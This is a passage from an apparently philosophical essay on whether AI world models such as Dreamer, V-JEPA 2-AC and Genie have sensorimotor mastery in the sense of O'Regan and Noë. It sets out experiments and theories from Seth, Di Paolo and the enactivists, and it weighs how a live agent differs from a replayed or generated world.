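Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on more than 150 tasks with the same settings throughout, and report that it matched or beat algorithms designed for particular sets of tasks. The best-known result comes from Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires a sequence of 12 items, such as a wooden and then a stone pickaxe. Dreamer started without any human data. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time, and none of the other algorithms in the comparison found any. The researchers made the task easier in two ways: the agent could craft items with single commands, and blocks broke faster than usual.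 Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer plays continuously for about nine days before it finds a diamond, which takes an expert player 20 to 30 minutes. (Sixty-four copies of the game ran at once, which is why nine days could contain so much game time.)

Dreamer chooses its actions to earn reward, but the codes it acts on come mainly from learning to reconstruct its sensory input. In a further test, performance fell much more when the researchers stopped frame reconstruction from influencing the codes than when they stopped rewards from doing so.

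### An agent that learned from other people's play

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft world model that needed few action labels, is also an agent, and it reached diamonds without playing the real game during training. Its world model learned from recordings of human play. Hafner and colleagues then added a policy that first imitated the human players and later improved through rollouts imagined by the world model.

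They took two precautions against a world model that predicts success too often. They trained the policy on extra clips in which the player completed a task, but kept those clips out of the world model's training, since a model that learns mostly from successes will predict success. They also arranged the network so that information about the current task reaches the policy but not the predictions of future frames. Players looking for iron tend to find it, so a model given that task could predict iron just because the player was looking for it. With this arrangement, the task can affect the predictions only through the player's actions.

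In testing, the finished agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. It used an ordinary mouse and keyboard interface, without Dreamer's crafting commands, and followed a fixed sequence of prompts that specified the next item to look for. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built by training Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The finished agent rarely found diamonds, but it could act successfully in a game it had never played, using a world model learned entirely from other people's actions.

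People can also play inside Dreamer 4's world model. In a test of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or riding a boat, a human player completed 14. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft generator, the player completed five. Oasis often failed at building because, after a few blocks, it added large structures the player had not built. Similarly, GameNGen tends to produce an enemy when the player shoots at nothing. In both cases, the pictures follow what players usually go on to do.

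The same Dreamer 4 network has served as an environment for a human player, an imagined environment for training a policy, and part of an agent playing the real game. Its learned model of what the keys do was much the same in all three roles.

### Taking the policy away

Suppose we record a live session, then remove Dreamer's actor and replay the recorded frames and actions to the world model. Apart from random variation in the sampled codes, every step up to the actor's choice has the same result as in the live session. The summary hₜ still depends on the last action, the model still predicts a code before each frame arrives, and the frame still replaces the prediction. A probe that could read the agent's position from the codes during play could still do so during the replay.

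In the replay, the codes no longer influence the next frame, because it is already in the file. In the live agent, a slight change to hₜ in the middle of a session may lead the actor to turn left instead of right, and the next frame will then show what is on the left.

This is the difference between a sensorimotor environment and a habitat. For the habitat, Buhrmann and colleagues replace the partial derivative ∂s/∂m with the total derivative ds/dm, in which the command depends on the agent's internal state. A replay can provide data for estimating the partial derivative but not the total one, because no command in a replay depends on the model's internal state. The file contains one path through the live agent's habitat, but a habitat is the whole set of paths the agent would take from different starting points and internal states.

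How much this matters depends on what one takes perception to be. Someone who thinks that perceiving is having the right internal states, produced in the right way by the senses, should say that the replayed model perceives as much as the live one did. A sensorimotor theorist should say that the exploration has stopped and only a record of it remains. The replay lacks a connection to the actor, since reconnecting the actor would restore the sensorimotor habitat at once without adding to the world model's knowledge.

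Some robot controllers differ sharply from this, because their stored experience is used only to produce movement. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, built a simulated robot whose controller records combinations of sensor readings and motor activity. The controller finds stretches of its past that resemble the present and tends to repeat what it did then. It strengthens or weakens each stretch according to whether repeating it helps maintain a network of established behaviours. The robot has a habitat, but it doesn't predict frames or codes. It learned to tell objects apart through a mixture of random movements and repetition.

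Woolford and Egbert also argue that an agent's own activity should produce the norms it follows, whereas robots that improve by scoring well on a task get their standard of success from outside. This objection applies to Dreamer, whose reward comes from its developers. Dreamer still has a habitat, which depends only on the loop, and sensorimotor coordinations, which need a task. But the objection leaves open whether the task is Dreamer's own in the sense these theorists care about.

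### A planner that queries a predictor

V-JEPA 2-AC combines passive and action-conditioned training. *V-JEPA 2* first trained an encoder on 22 million videos and images without actions, by having it predict missing parts of videos. It then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. This network receives the code for the current frame, the gripper's position and a proposed change in that position, and predicts the code for the next frame.

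Neither network chooses anything. A planner looks for the sequence of actions a that minimises

‖P(a; sₖ, zₖ) − z_goal‖₁,

where P is the predicted code after those actions, sₖ and zₖ are the current gripper position and frame code, and z_goal is the code for a picture of the goal. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

The encoder processes each frame separately and receives no actions, so the arm's last movement doesn't affect how the system interprets the current frame. The system uses actions only during planning, to predict what would happen next. Dreamer also uses them to interpret its input.

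The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions, and in one laboratory also with Cosmos. The success rates below are from the laboratory where they tested all three, with ten trials per task.

| Task | Octo | Cosmos with planner | V-JEPA 2-AC with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
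| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Some of V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage over Cosmos may come from a more thorough search. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't have to generate pictures, so its planner could try ten times as many actions and still took only 16 seconds per movement, compared with four minutes for Cosmos.

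One of V-JEPA 2-AC's weaknesses involves sensorimotor contingencies. The same command can move the arm left or right in the picture, depending on the camera's viewpoint. The model has to infer that viewpoint from the picture, and it often cannot when the robot's base is out of sight. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. O'Regan and Noë's engineers could have solved this problem by pulling a lever and watching which way the picture moved. V-JEPA 2-AC makes such movements constantly, but it bases each plan on only the current frame and gripper position, so it does not use the results of earlier movements to infer how its commands will change the picture.

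The complete system has a sensorimotor habitat, because each picture affects the next movement, which in turn affects the next picture. But this habitat is rather limited, since the arm waits while the planner runs and almost nothing carries over from one plan to the next. In the pick-and-place tasks, the system works towards three goal pictures in turn and switches after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the gripper is holding anything.

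### An agent inside a generated world

The agent in V-JEPA 2-AC uses its predictor to choose actions, but a predictor can also generate the world in which an agent acts. SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is a version of Google's Gemini model that developers trained to play video games, mostly on recordings of people playing. It receives the frames on the screen and sends keyboard and mouse commands, with no access to the game's internal data. The team also placed it in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, none of which it had encountered in training.

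Here Genie sends SIMA a frame, SIMA responds with an action, and Genie generates frames predicting the result. SIMA has a habitat in this arrangement, as it does in an ordinary game, while Genie's position is the same as when a person plays. Being part of a closed loop isn't enough to give Genie a habitat, since the streets of a town are also part of a closed loop with the people who walk through them.

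If we count SIMA and Genie as one system, with SIMA as its policy and Genie as its world model, that system receives no observations from outside itself. The habitat it explores is its own output. This resembles Dreamer during an imagined rollout, but Dreamer also uses its world model when it receives real frames, whereas SIMA doesn't use Genie to model a world outside Genie.

Pairing SIMA with Genie could still affect what SIMA learns. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA can improve by practising in new environments, including generated ones, while Gemini models set the tasks and judge the results. This gives an agent experience of its own actions in far more places than developers could build by hand, but any mistakes in the generated worlds become part of what it practises. The team assessed SIMA's play in Genie's worlds only qualitatively, so there are no success rates to compare with its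 results in games.

### Actions and future frames from one model

Recent robotics research has produced models that generate actions and future frames together, which Zhu calls world-action models. Some use a shared internal representation, while others connect two generators that exchange information. They build on the joint distribution that contains both a policy and a world model. With o′ for the next observation, one can write it in two ways:

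P(a, o′ | history) = P(a | history) × P(o′ | history, a)

P(a, o′ | history) = P(o′ | history) × P(a | history, o′)

In the top line, a policy chooses an action, and an action-conditioned model then predicts the result. In the bottom line, the system first predicts what will happen next, and an inverse model then infers which action would bring it about. At the corridor junction, the second kind of system might generate a view of the left-hand passage and then infer that it has to turn left to see it.

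A passive video model estimates P(o′ | history). In this arrangement, a passive prediction therefore determines which observation the robot aims for, and the inverse model encodes which movement goes with which change. A robot that learned from the corridor footage would turn left about 70% of the time, unless its task required something else.

Whether a world-action model has a habitat depends on how it is run. If a robot carries out the generated actions and its camera supplies the next observation, the loop between action and observation runs through the world. If the model instead continues from its own generated frames, it produces a video of a robot acting and the commands that would go with it.

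Even on a real robot, the contribution of the predicted frames may be unclear. A system that chooses the action first can act without computing any frames, and if developers leave them out to save time, the robot runs only a policy. Learning to predict frames may have improved the policy's internal representations, but the robot no longer predicts the results of its movements as it moves. If the system instead predicts the result first, the predicted frame affects the action, so removing it would change what the robot does.

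| Arrangement | What chooses the actions | What predicts the results | Sensorimotor habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person playing GameNGen or Genie | The person | The generator | The person has one |
| Generator receiving a walker's camera stream | The walker | The generator | The walker has one |
| Dreamer or Dreamer 4 in a real game | The actor | The world model | Yes |
| Dreamer's world model with a replayed log | Nothing during the replay | The world model | No |
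| V-JEPA 2-AC on a robot arm | The planner | The second network | Yes, though a thin one |
| SIMA in a Genie world | SIMA | Genie | SIMA has one |
| World-action model on a robot | The model's action output | The model's frame output | Yes |

### An indicator for outputs that affect inputs

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed 14 properties drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They developed the approach further in a journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They treat each property as making consciousness more likely, but not as proof of it. One property, which they call embodiment, is that a system models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses this model in perception or control. This definition doesn't require a physical body.

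Applied to an interactive generator, the indicator gives a surprising result. The generator's outputs are frames and its inputs are key presses. What it models is how its inputs should affect its outputs, which is the wrong way round. To model how its outputs affect its inputs, Genie would have to predict what players do when they see its pictures. WHAM comes nearer to this than most generators, but it makes no use of its predictions of controller input while someone is playing. (A generator's frames do return to it as part of its history, but that effect is just a copy, and there is nothing about it to learn.)

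Dreamer satisfies the indicator fairly clearly. It outputs actions, receives frames, and has a world model that predicts how its actions affect those frames. It uses the model for control, because the actor trains on the model's predictions and acts on its states. It apparently also uses the model for perception, because the encoder combines each frame with a summary that includes the last action. V-JEPA 2-AC with its planner and arm uses its model only for control, but the indicator requires only control or perception, not both. The replayed world model does not satisfy the indicator, because the actions it receives are no longer outputs of the system.

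SIMA is harder to judge. Its outputs affect its inputs, but it has no separate component that predicts those effects, and playing well does not show that its network has learned to predict them. Genie's predictions don't count towards SIMA meeting the indicator, because Genie supplies SIMA's inputs and SIMA never uses it to predict an action's results before acting. A world-action model satisfies the indicator if the predicted frames help to determine the action. If developers switch the frames off, whether it does so depends, as with SIMA, on what the remaining network has learned about the results of its own movements.

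## Is predicting the results of actions the same as mastering them?

A world model makes the same predictions when it replays a log as it did inside a live agent. If mastering sensorimotor contingencies just means being able to predict how each possible movement would change one's sensory input, then the model keeps its mastery without the actor, and an interactive generator that never had an actor could have mastery too. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's theory of perception comes close to supporting this view.

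### Mastery as a model of what would happen

O'Regan and Noë's theory requires mastery but does not specify what mastery consists of in the brain. *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (Seth, 2014) fills this gap with predictive processing, the view that the brain has no direct access to the causes of its sensory signals and so has to infer them. On this view, the brain uses a generative model to predict the signals a given cause would produce. When the actual signals differ from the prediction, the brain can reduce the error by revising the inferred cause or by moving the body so that the signals match the prediction.

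Seth argues that a model that predicts only the current flow of signals would not amount to mastery, because mastery concerns what would happen under different actions. His generative models therefore also encode how the input would change under a large repertoire of possible actions, including ones the perceiver never performs. He calls such models counterfactually rich.

One of his examples comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, whose mathematics he builds on. You sit in a garden and notice something fluttering at the edge of your view. The best explanation is a bird. The model also predicts what you would see if you looked straight at the fluttering, and how reliable that view would be. Since a direct look should reduce your uncertainty most, you turn your eyes to it and find out whether it is a bird.

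Seth uses counterfactual richness to explain perceptual presence, the sense that a thing is really there. We see only the front of a tomato but experience it as a whole object, because the brain's model includes how it would look from other angles. Nobody can look behind the pipe in René Magritte's painting, so the model has less to include and we experience the pipe as an image. His main test case is synaesthesia, in which a letter may evoke a colour, or a sound may evoke a shape. These experiences are vivid, but people with synaesthesia don't usually take them to be part of the real world. When music evokes shapes, for example, closing or moving the eyes doesn't change them, so a model has little to learn about how actions would affect them.

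On this account, action is not "constitutively necessary" for presence. You can experience a tomato as present without any urge to walk round it, as long as you have the predictions.

### How well a video model fits

An action-conditioned model can predict what would happen if a given action were taken. GameNGen, for example, can continue the same 64 frames with any key press, including those the player never makes.

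In one respect, some video models fit the theory better than Friston's mathematics does. Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014), in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, point out that his equations represent each prediction as a bell curve, which has a single peak. Suppose you can see only the base of a fruit that could be an apple or a pear. If you turned it, you would expect to see a round shape or a cone, and hardly ever anything in between. A bell curve cannot express this, because it makes the shapes in between at least as likely as the less likely of the two. The Atari model had a similar problem when it averaged two possible futures into a blur. A diffusion model can instead generate an apple on one run and a pear on the next.

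The fit is poorer when it comes to the causes of present input. Seth's model infers what is out there and predicts what would follow from each action. If x stands for the cause and a for the action, it contains both

P(x | input so far) and P(next input | x, a).

A video model only has to predict the combined result, P(next frame | history, a). It may compute something like x to do so, because what comes into view after a turn depends on what is in the room. But its training does not require this, and when GameNGen produces an enemy because the player shot at nothing, it is not relying on a sound inference about what is in the room.

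Seth also requires the counterfactual predictions to be an explicit part of the model. GameNGen's weights determine what it would compute for each key, but it doesn't compute the view to the left or right until somebody presses one. In Seth's theory, a person's predictions about actions not taken already help determine where the eyes go and whether a tomato seems present, even if the person doesn't picture the back of it. If a GameNGen player presses left, hopeless predictions for pressing right wouldn't make the next frame any worse.

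Dreamer comes closer on both counts. It encodes each incoming frame, and its predictions about alternative actions have shaped its policy.

### Preparing a finger, seeing a symbol

If such predictions matter to human vision, preparing to act should affect what people see. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* (Skora, Seth and Scott, 2021) tested this with abstract symbols. Over 120 trials, volunteers learned to respond to one symbol with the index finger, to respond to another with the little finger, and not to respond to a third.

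The researchers then hid the symbols using continuous flash suppression. One eye sees a pattern of coloured rectangles that changes ten times a second, while the other is shown the symbol, which stays invisible for some seconds. The volunteers pressed a key when they saw the symbol, using whichever finger the researchers had told them to prepare. If preparing a finger movement also involves predicting the matching symbol, volunteers should see that symbol sooner.

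| Symbol | Average time to report it, experiment 1 (49 people) | Experiment 2 (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the prepared finger | 6,311 ms | 6,516 ms |
| Trained with the other finger | 6,356 ms | 6,809 ms |
| Trained with no action | 6,280 ms | 6,691 ms |
| New | 6,207 ms | 6,340 ms |

In the first experiment, the matching symbol was only 45 milliseconds faster than the mismatched one, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect. Skora and colleagues suspected that using the same finger for a whole block of trials had made the movement automatic, so in the second experiment they varied the finger from trial to trial. They also postponed a judgement about a line drawn on the symbol until after the key press, because it had probably added noise. The difference grew to 293 milliseconds, or about 4% of the waiting time, and the combined results strongly favoured an effect.

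This result calls for caution, partly because each person met each kind of pairing only twice. The analysis allowed for differences between people in overall speed but not in the size of the effect, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Skora and colleagues also could not rule out that the volunteers responded sooner without seeing the symbols sooner, since a symbol that has just become visible could speed up the finger trained with it. Their theory does not readily explain why responses to the new symbol were the fastest.

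It is also unclear which result would have counted against the general idea that sensorimotor predictions affect perception. Some researchers think that the brain cancels the predicted effects of its own movements. On that view, a matching symbol should take longer to appear, so a delay would have supported the idea too.

The experiment would not settle whether predicting the results of actions is the same as mastering them, even if it were run flawlessly. The volunteers learned which movement to make when they saw a symbol, whereas a sensorimotor contingency links a movement to the sensory result that follows. Skora and colleagues acknowledge this, and call what they trained a simpler mapping. More importantly, every volunteer learned by acting. A more informative experiment would have one group learn what some movements do by making them, and another by watching a recording of the first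 group's movements and their results. If both groups then saw the hidden objects equally soon, knowing what the movements do would be enough for this effect, whether people learned it by acting or by watching.

### Seeing while paralysed

People who can't move at all provide a more direct argument. Aizawa (2006), in *Understanding the embodiment of perception*, accepts that perception is embodied in the obvious sense that a creature needs a body to turn light or sound into nerve signals, and asks whether it is embodied in any deeper sense. He and other critics of action-based theories have argued that a completely paralysed person performs no bodily actions but can still see, so perceiving is not a kind of bodily action.

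Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011) provide evidence for the second premise in *Visual experiences during paralysis*. They gave six awake volunteers a drug that paralysed all their voluntary muscles, including those that move the eyes. The researchers held the volunteers' eyelids open with a soft probe, and electrical recordings confirmed that their eyes were still. Afterwards, all six reported that their vision had seemed normal, apart from partial fading in one case and a displaced contact lens in another.

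So people can see while they are not moving. But the volunteers were trying to move, and this changed what they saw. In a dark room with one small light, four of the six saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look. Three could make it trace shapes such as circles and triangles at will. In a lit room, only one saw the surroundings move. Four others had a different illusion, in which a face at the edge of their view became as clear as if they were looking straight at it.

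Whitham and colleagues conclude that a copy of the command to the eye muscles contributes directly to visual experience. The command had more influence in the dark than in a lit room, where the unmoving image mostly outweighed it. This fits Seth's theory, because a command with no physical result changed what people saw, much as a prediction of its result might. The evidence comes from the recollections of six people who knew the research well but did not know what earlier volunteers had experienced.

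Noë replies to arguments of this kind that his theory never required constant movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later statement that seeing depends on "an appreciation of the sensory effects of movement", which a paralysed person still has. This reply meets the objection, but if seeing depends on appreciating the effects of movement, the fact that a predictor doesn't move no longer counts against it.

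Noë sets a stricter requirement in *Precis of Action in perception* (Noë, 2006), where he describes perception as a skilful activity of the whole animal, not a process in the brain. The paralysed volunteers were perhaps engaged in such an activity when they shifted their attention from one face to another, since O'Regan and Noë count shifts of attention as exploration. A video generator has no obvious equivalent. Its network weights some parts of the history more than others when it computes a frame, but this doesn't bring in any new information.

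The evidence that people need sensorimotor mastery to see is also disputed. Noë describes cases of "experiential blindness", in which the senses work but experience fails because the person no longer understands how movement changes what they sense. His examples include people who have just put on goggles that turn the image upside down. Aizawa and Fred Adams object that such people simply have a sensory deficit. *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) accepts that the objection exposes limitations in Noë's theory, but argues that perception and action still depend on each other.

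The paralyzed volunteers had spent a lifetime moving their eyes before the drug stopped them, so their results are about keeping a skill. Experiments with prisms come closer to showing how people acquire one. Richard Held and colleagues had people watch their own hand through prisms that shifted the view sideways. People adapted when they moved the hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it along the same path. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, later studies found that people also adapted when someone else moved their limbs, and even when they kept still, provided the mismatch between where they saw the hand and where they felt it was obvious enough. Moving the hand themselves seems to help mainly by letting people feel more precisely where it is.

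The kitten experiment that inspired the tandem study of Atari agents is open to a similar doubt. Only the kittens that walked developed normal responses to depth, such as refusing to step over an apparent cliff. But riding in the carriage may have disrupted the other kittens' inborn reflexes, or they may have seen the drop without knowing what edges mean for walking. Together, the animal and human results give limited support to the idea that good information about the effects of movements matters more to learners than making the movements themselves. An action-conditioned model gets at least some of that information from its logs.

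### What the world adds

In *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, Di Paolo (2014) replies to Seth by distinguishing two readings of mastery. The first, which he calls "in-the-head" even for agents without a skull, is that mastery consists entirely of the agent's internal states. This reading covers both Seth's generative models and a network's weights. The second is that mastery also includes part of the world.

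Di Paolo supports the second reading with the example of walking on a slope. Even while climbing, the walker has a tendency to move downhill, which comes from the walker and the slope together and is real whether or not the walker can detect it. The walker could easily slip from any actual path into many nearby ones, and a skilled walker is sensitive to them. He suggests that perceptual presence might be this kind of sensitivity. If so, the world does more than send signals that correct a model, because signals reflect only what actually happens, while the slope also shapes what could happen. He concludes that a rich counterfactual model can affect presence but cannot fully determine it.

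He cites simulations in which an agent's dynamics were strikingly different when it interacted with its surroundings than when it received recorded input. This finding does not apply to every replay, since Dreamer's world model can go through the same internal states when it processes a log as it did when it ran live.

The weakest premise is that presence would have nothing to do with the world if it depended only on what is in the head. Seth notes that the things we see in dreams seem present, even though a dreamer running from a dog is not interacting with one, and he attributes this to rich models. Di Paolo could answer that the dreamer has met dogs before, since he insists that counterfactual knowledge must come from actual encounters. But then mastery requires the world only while it is being acquired. A video model's training data also come from encounters with a world, even if those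 encounters were someone else's.

If we leave out the dreams, the slope example is a better argument against generators. A generator can learn to make the view drift downhill when the player lets go of the keys, but the drift happens only if the network produces it. Gravity pulls on a robot's arm even if the robot's world model doesn't cover gravity. On Di Paolo's reading, the robot's model could be one part of mastery, which also involves the arm and the table.

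### Attunement without a model

Radical enactivists, the best known of whom are Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, deny that basic perception depends on knowledge with content, meaning knowledge that represents the world correctly or incorrectly. As Seth describes their view, even practical knowledge is not enough for perception unless the perceiver is exercising it in ongoing interaction with the surroundings.

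Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar, in *Perceptual presence enacted*, apply the view to Seth's theory. They agree that a perceiver must be sensitive to the statistical structure of its environment. But they argue that this doesn't require an inner model, just as planets don't need to represent Newton's laws to follow them. On their account, an organism sees a tree as solid because it is attuned to the tree's properties and can encounter those properties by interacting with it further. Attunement can go wrong, as when an animal mistakes a reflection in a pond for a fly, but trying to catch the fly soon corrects the mistake.

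They use the same idea to explain why synaesthetic colours seem unreal. The experience of such a colour persists because nothing in the world contradicts it, but nothing supports it either. A tomato's colour is supported because the tomato keeps behaving as a red thing should.

Much of this argument is about whether mastery needs a model. The bump-finding agent seems to manage without predictions, which suggests that mastery sometimes doesn't need one. A model could still be another way to have mastery. The argument counts against video models only where it requires ongoing interaction and claims that interaction is what corrects a perceiver's mistakes.

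A defender of prediction can also question the comparison with the planets, which cannot be wrong about their orbits. The animal at the pond was wrong about the fly, and its behaviour changed when the fly was not there. Expecting a fly and failing to find one looks a lot like a prediction error. Myin and colleagues would say that the animal was merely mismatched with its surroundings, and that past interactions had prepared it for a different course of events. It is hard to see what experiment would distinguish this preparedness from a prediction that the brain stores in some form other than a picture or a sentence.

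### Is a running model exercising anything?

O'Regan and Noë require a perceiver to be exercising its mastery of sensorimotor contingencies while it perceives, and a network's stored weights are at most latent mastery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their account holds that a perceiver first receives stimulation from an object, then uses it to retrieve the contingencies associated with that object.

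A rollout is harder to judge than stored weights. GameNGen uses what it has learned about doors when a door is on the screen, and what it has learned about walls when the player turns to a wall. This looks like the second step. But once the model has generated every frame in its history, no object is stimulating it, so the first step is missing.

*Discovering Latent States for Model Learning* (Hemion, 2016) gives a reason to think that the first step matters. Hemion, a roboticist, also interprets mastery in terms of predictive models, each of which captures how certain signals change in response to the agent's own actions. Each model works only in certain circumstances, such as when a particular object is present, so using it tests whether those circumstances hold. The agent perceives the object for as long as the interaction goes as predicted. Suppose a robot's sensor can give either of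 two readings for the same arm position, depending on something outside the robot. If the robot has a model for each situation, it can tell which situation it is in by moving its arm and seeing which model predicts correctly.

A rollout can't test anything in this way, because each predicted frame becomes the next observation. If the model predicts a monster behind the door, there will be a monster behind the door. In this respect GameNGen resembles a flight simulator. A pilot who practises in one exercises the skill of flying, while the simulator calculates what the plane would do. Its calculations may be more accurate than the pilot's expectations, but we don't say the simulator knows how to fly. Engineers wrote the simulator's equations while GameNGen learned its own, but that doesn't change what either system uses its predictions for.

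The same network could come closer to passing Hemion's test if its frames came from a walker's head-mounted camera, because its hypotheses could then fail. It still could not choose a movement to decide between two hypotheses, but the paralysed volunteers could see even though they couldn't carry out such movements.

### Is a key press a movement?

Suppose two developers each train a model on footage of a tomato against a plain background. One moves the camera around the tomato and logs the camera's direction. The other keeps the camera still, turns the tomato on a turntable, and logs the turntable's direction. With even lighting, the two sets of frames and labels could be identical, and so could the trained networks, even though only the first developer's labels describe the movement of a viewpoint.

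Wilkinson (2019) argues in *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* that the difference matters for perceptual presence. We see a tomato as three-dimensional because of how we expect it to look if it turned, and as present because of how we expect our view to change if we moved. A tomato rotating on a screensaver looks solid but doesn't seem to be in the room, because we know that walking round it would bring us to the back of the monitor. The networks in the tomato example could have either kind of expectation, depending on what is connected to the input. Footage of a whole room usually shows whether the camera or the object moved, because a moving camera also shifts the walls, but the camera's movement is an action only if the camera belongs to an agent.

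Evidence from virtual reality suggests that a key press is a poor substitute for bodily movement, even when a person makes it. Wilkinson reports that people feel more present in a crude virtual scene that responds to their head movements than in a realistic one that they steer with a joystick. At the edge of a virtual precipice, their heart rate rises more when the picture keeps up closely with their head movements, but making the precipice more realistic does not raise it further. One reason may be that a joystick adds a new contingency but leaves the old ones unsatisfied, because the scene on an ordinary screen still does not turn when the player's head moves.

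This doesn't show that an action has to involve muscles. Hemion takes the sensorimotor theory to imply that agents with quite different sensors and motors could engage in the same contingency, and would then perceive the same thing. The role of effort was already debated in the nineteenth century. Hermann Lotze thought we locate things in the visual field by the sensations of moving our eyes, while Hermann von Helmholtz thought we do it by the effort of will to move them. The movement of the light that the paralysed volunteers saw supports Helmholtz's view. But O'Regan and Noë do not include effort in their definition of a contingency, and the missile in their example turns without any effort.

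The missile does have a guidance system that issues the command to turn. A video generator receives a key press as an input, like its other inputs, and does not produce it. The network can learn just as much from the key press either way, but the action is the player's. A latent code is even less like an action, because the model infers it from a change in the view. It would not capture the paralysed volunteers' attempts to look to one side, because their eyes did not move and so the view did not change.

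Whether an action also needs a stake, meaning that something goes badly for the agent if the action is wrong, depends on the version of the theory. Noë's version does not seem to require one, because he separates appreciating the sensory effects of movement from knowing what to do about the things one sees. Myin and colleagues don't mention a stake either, but their account requires that the world can frustrate an action. An animal that snaps at a fly's reflection in water gets a mouthful of water. In a generated world, the model's prediction determines the outcome, so a player who reaches for the reflection catches a fly if the model predicts one.
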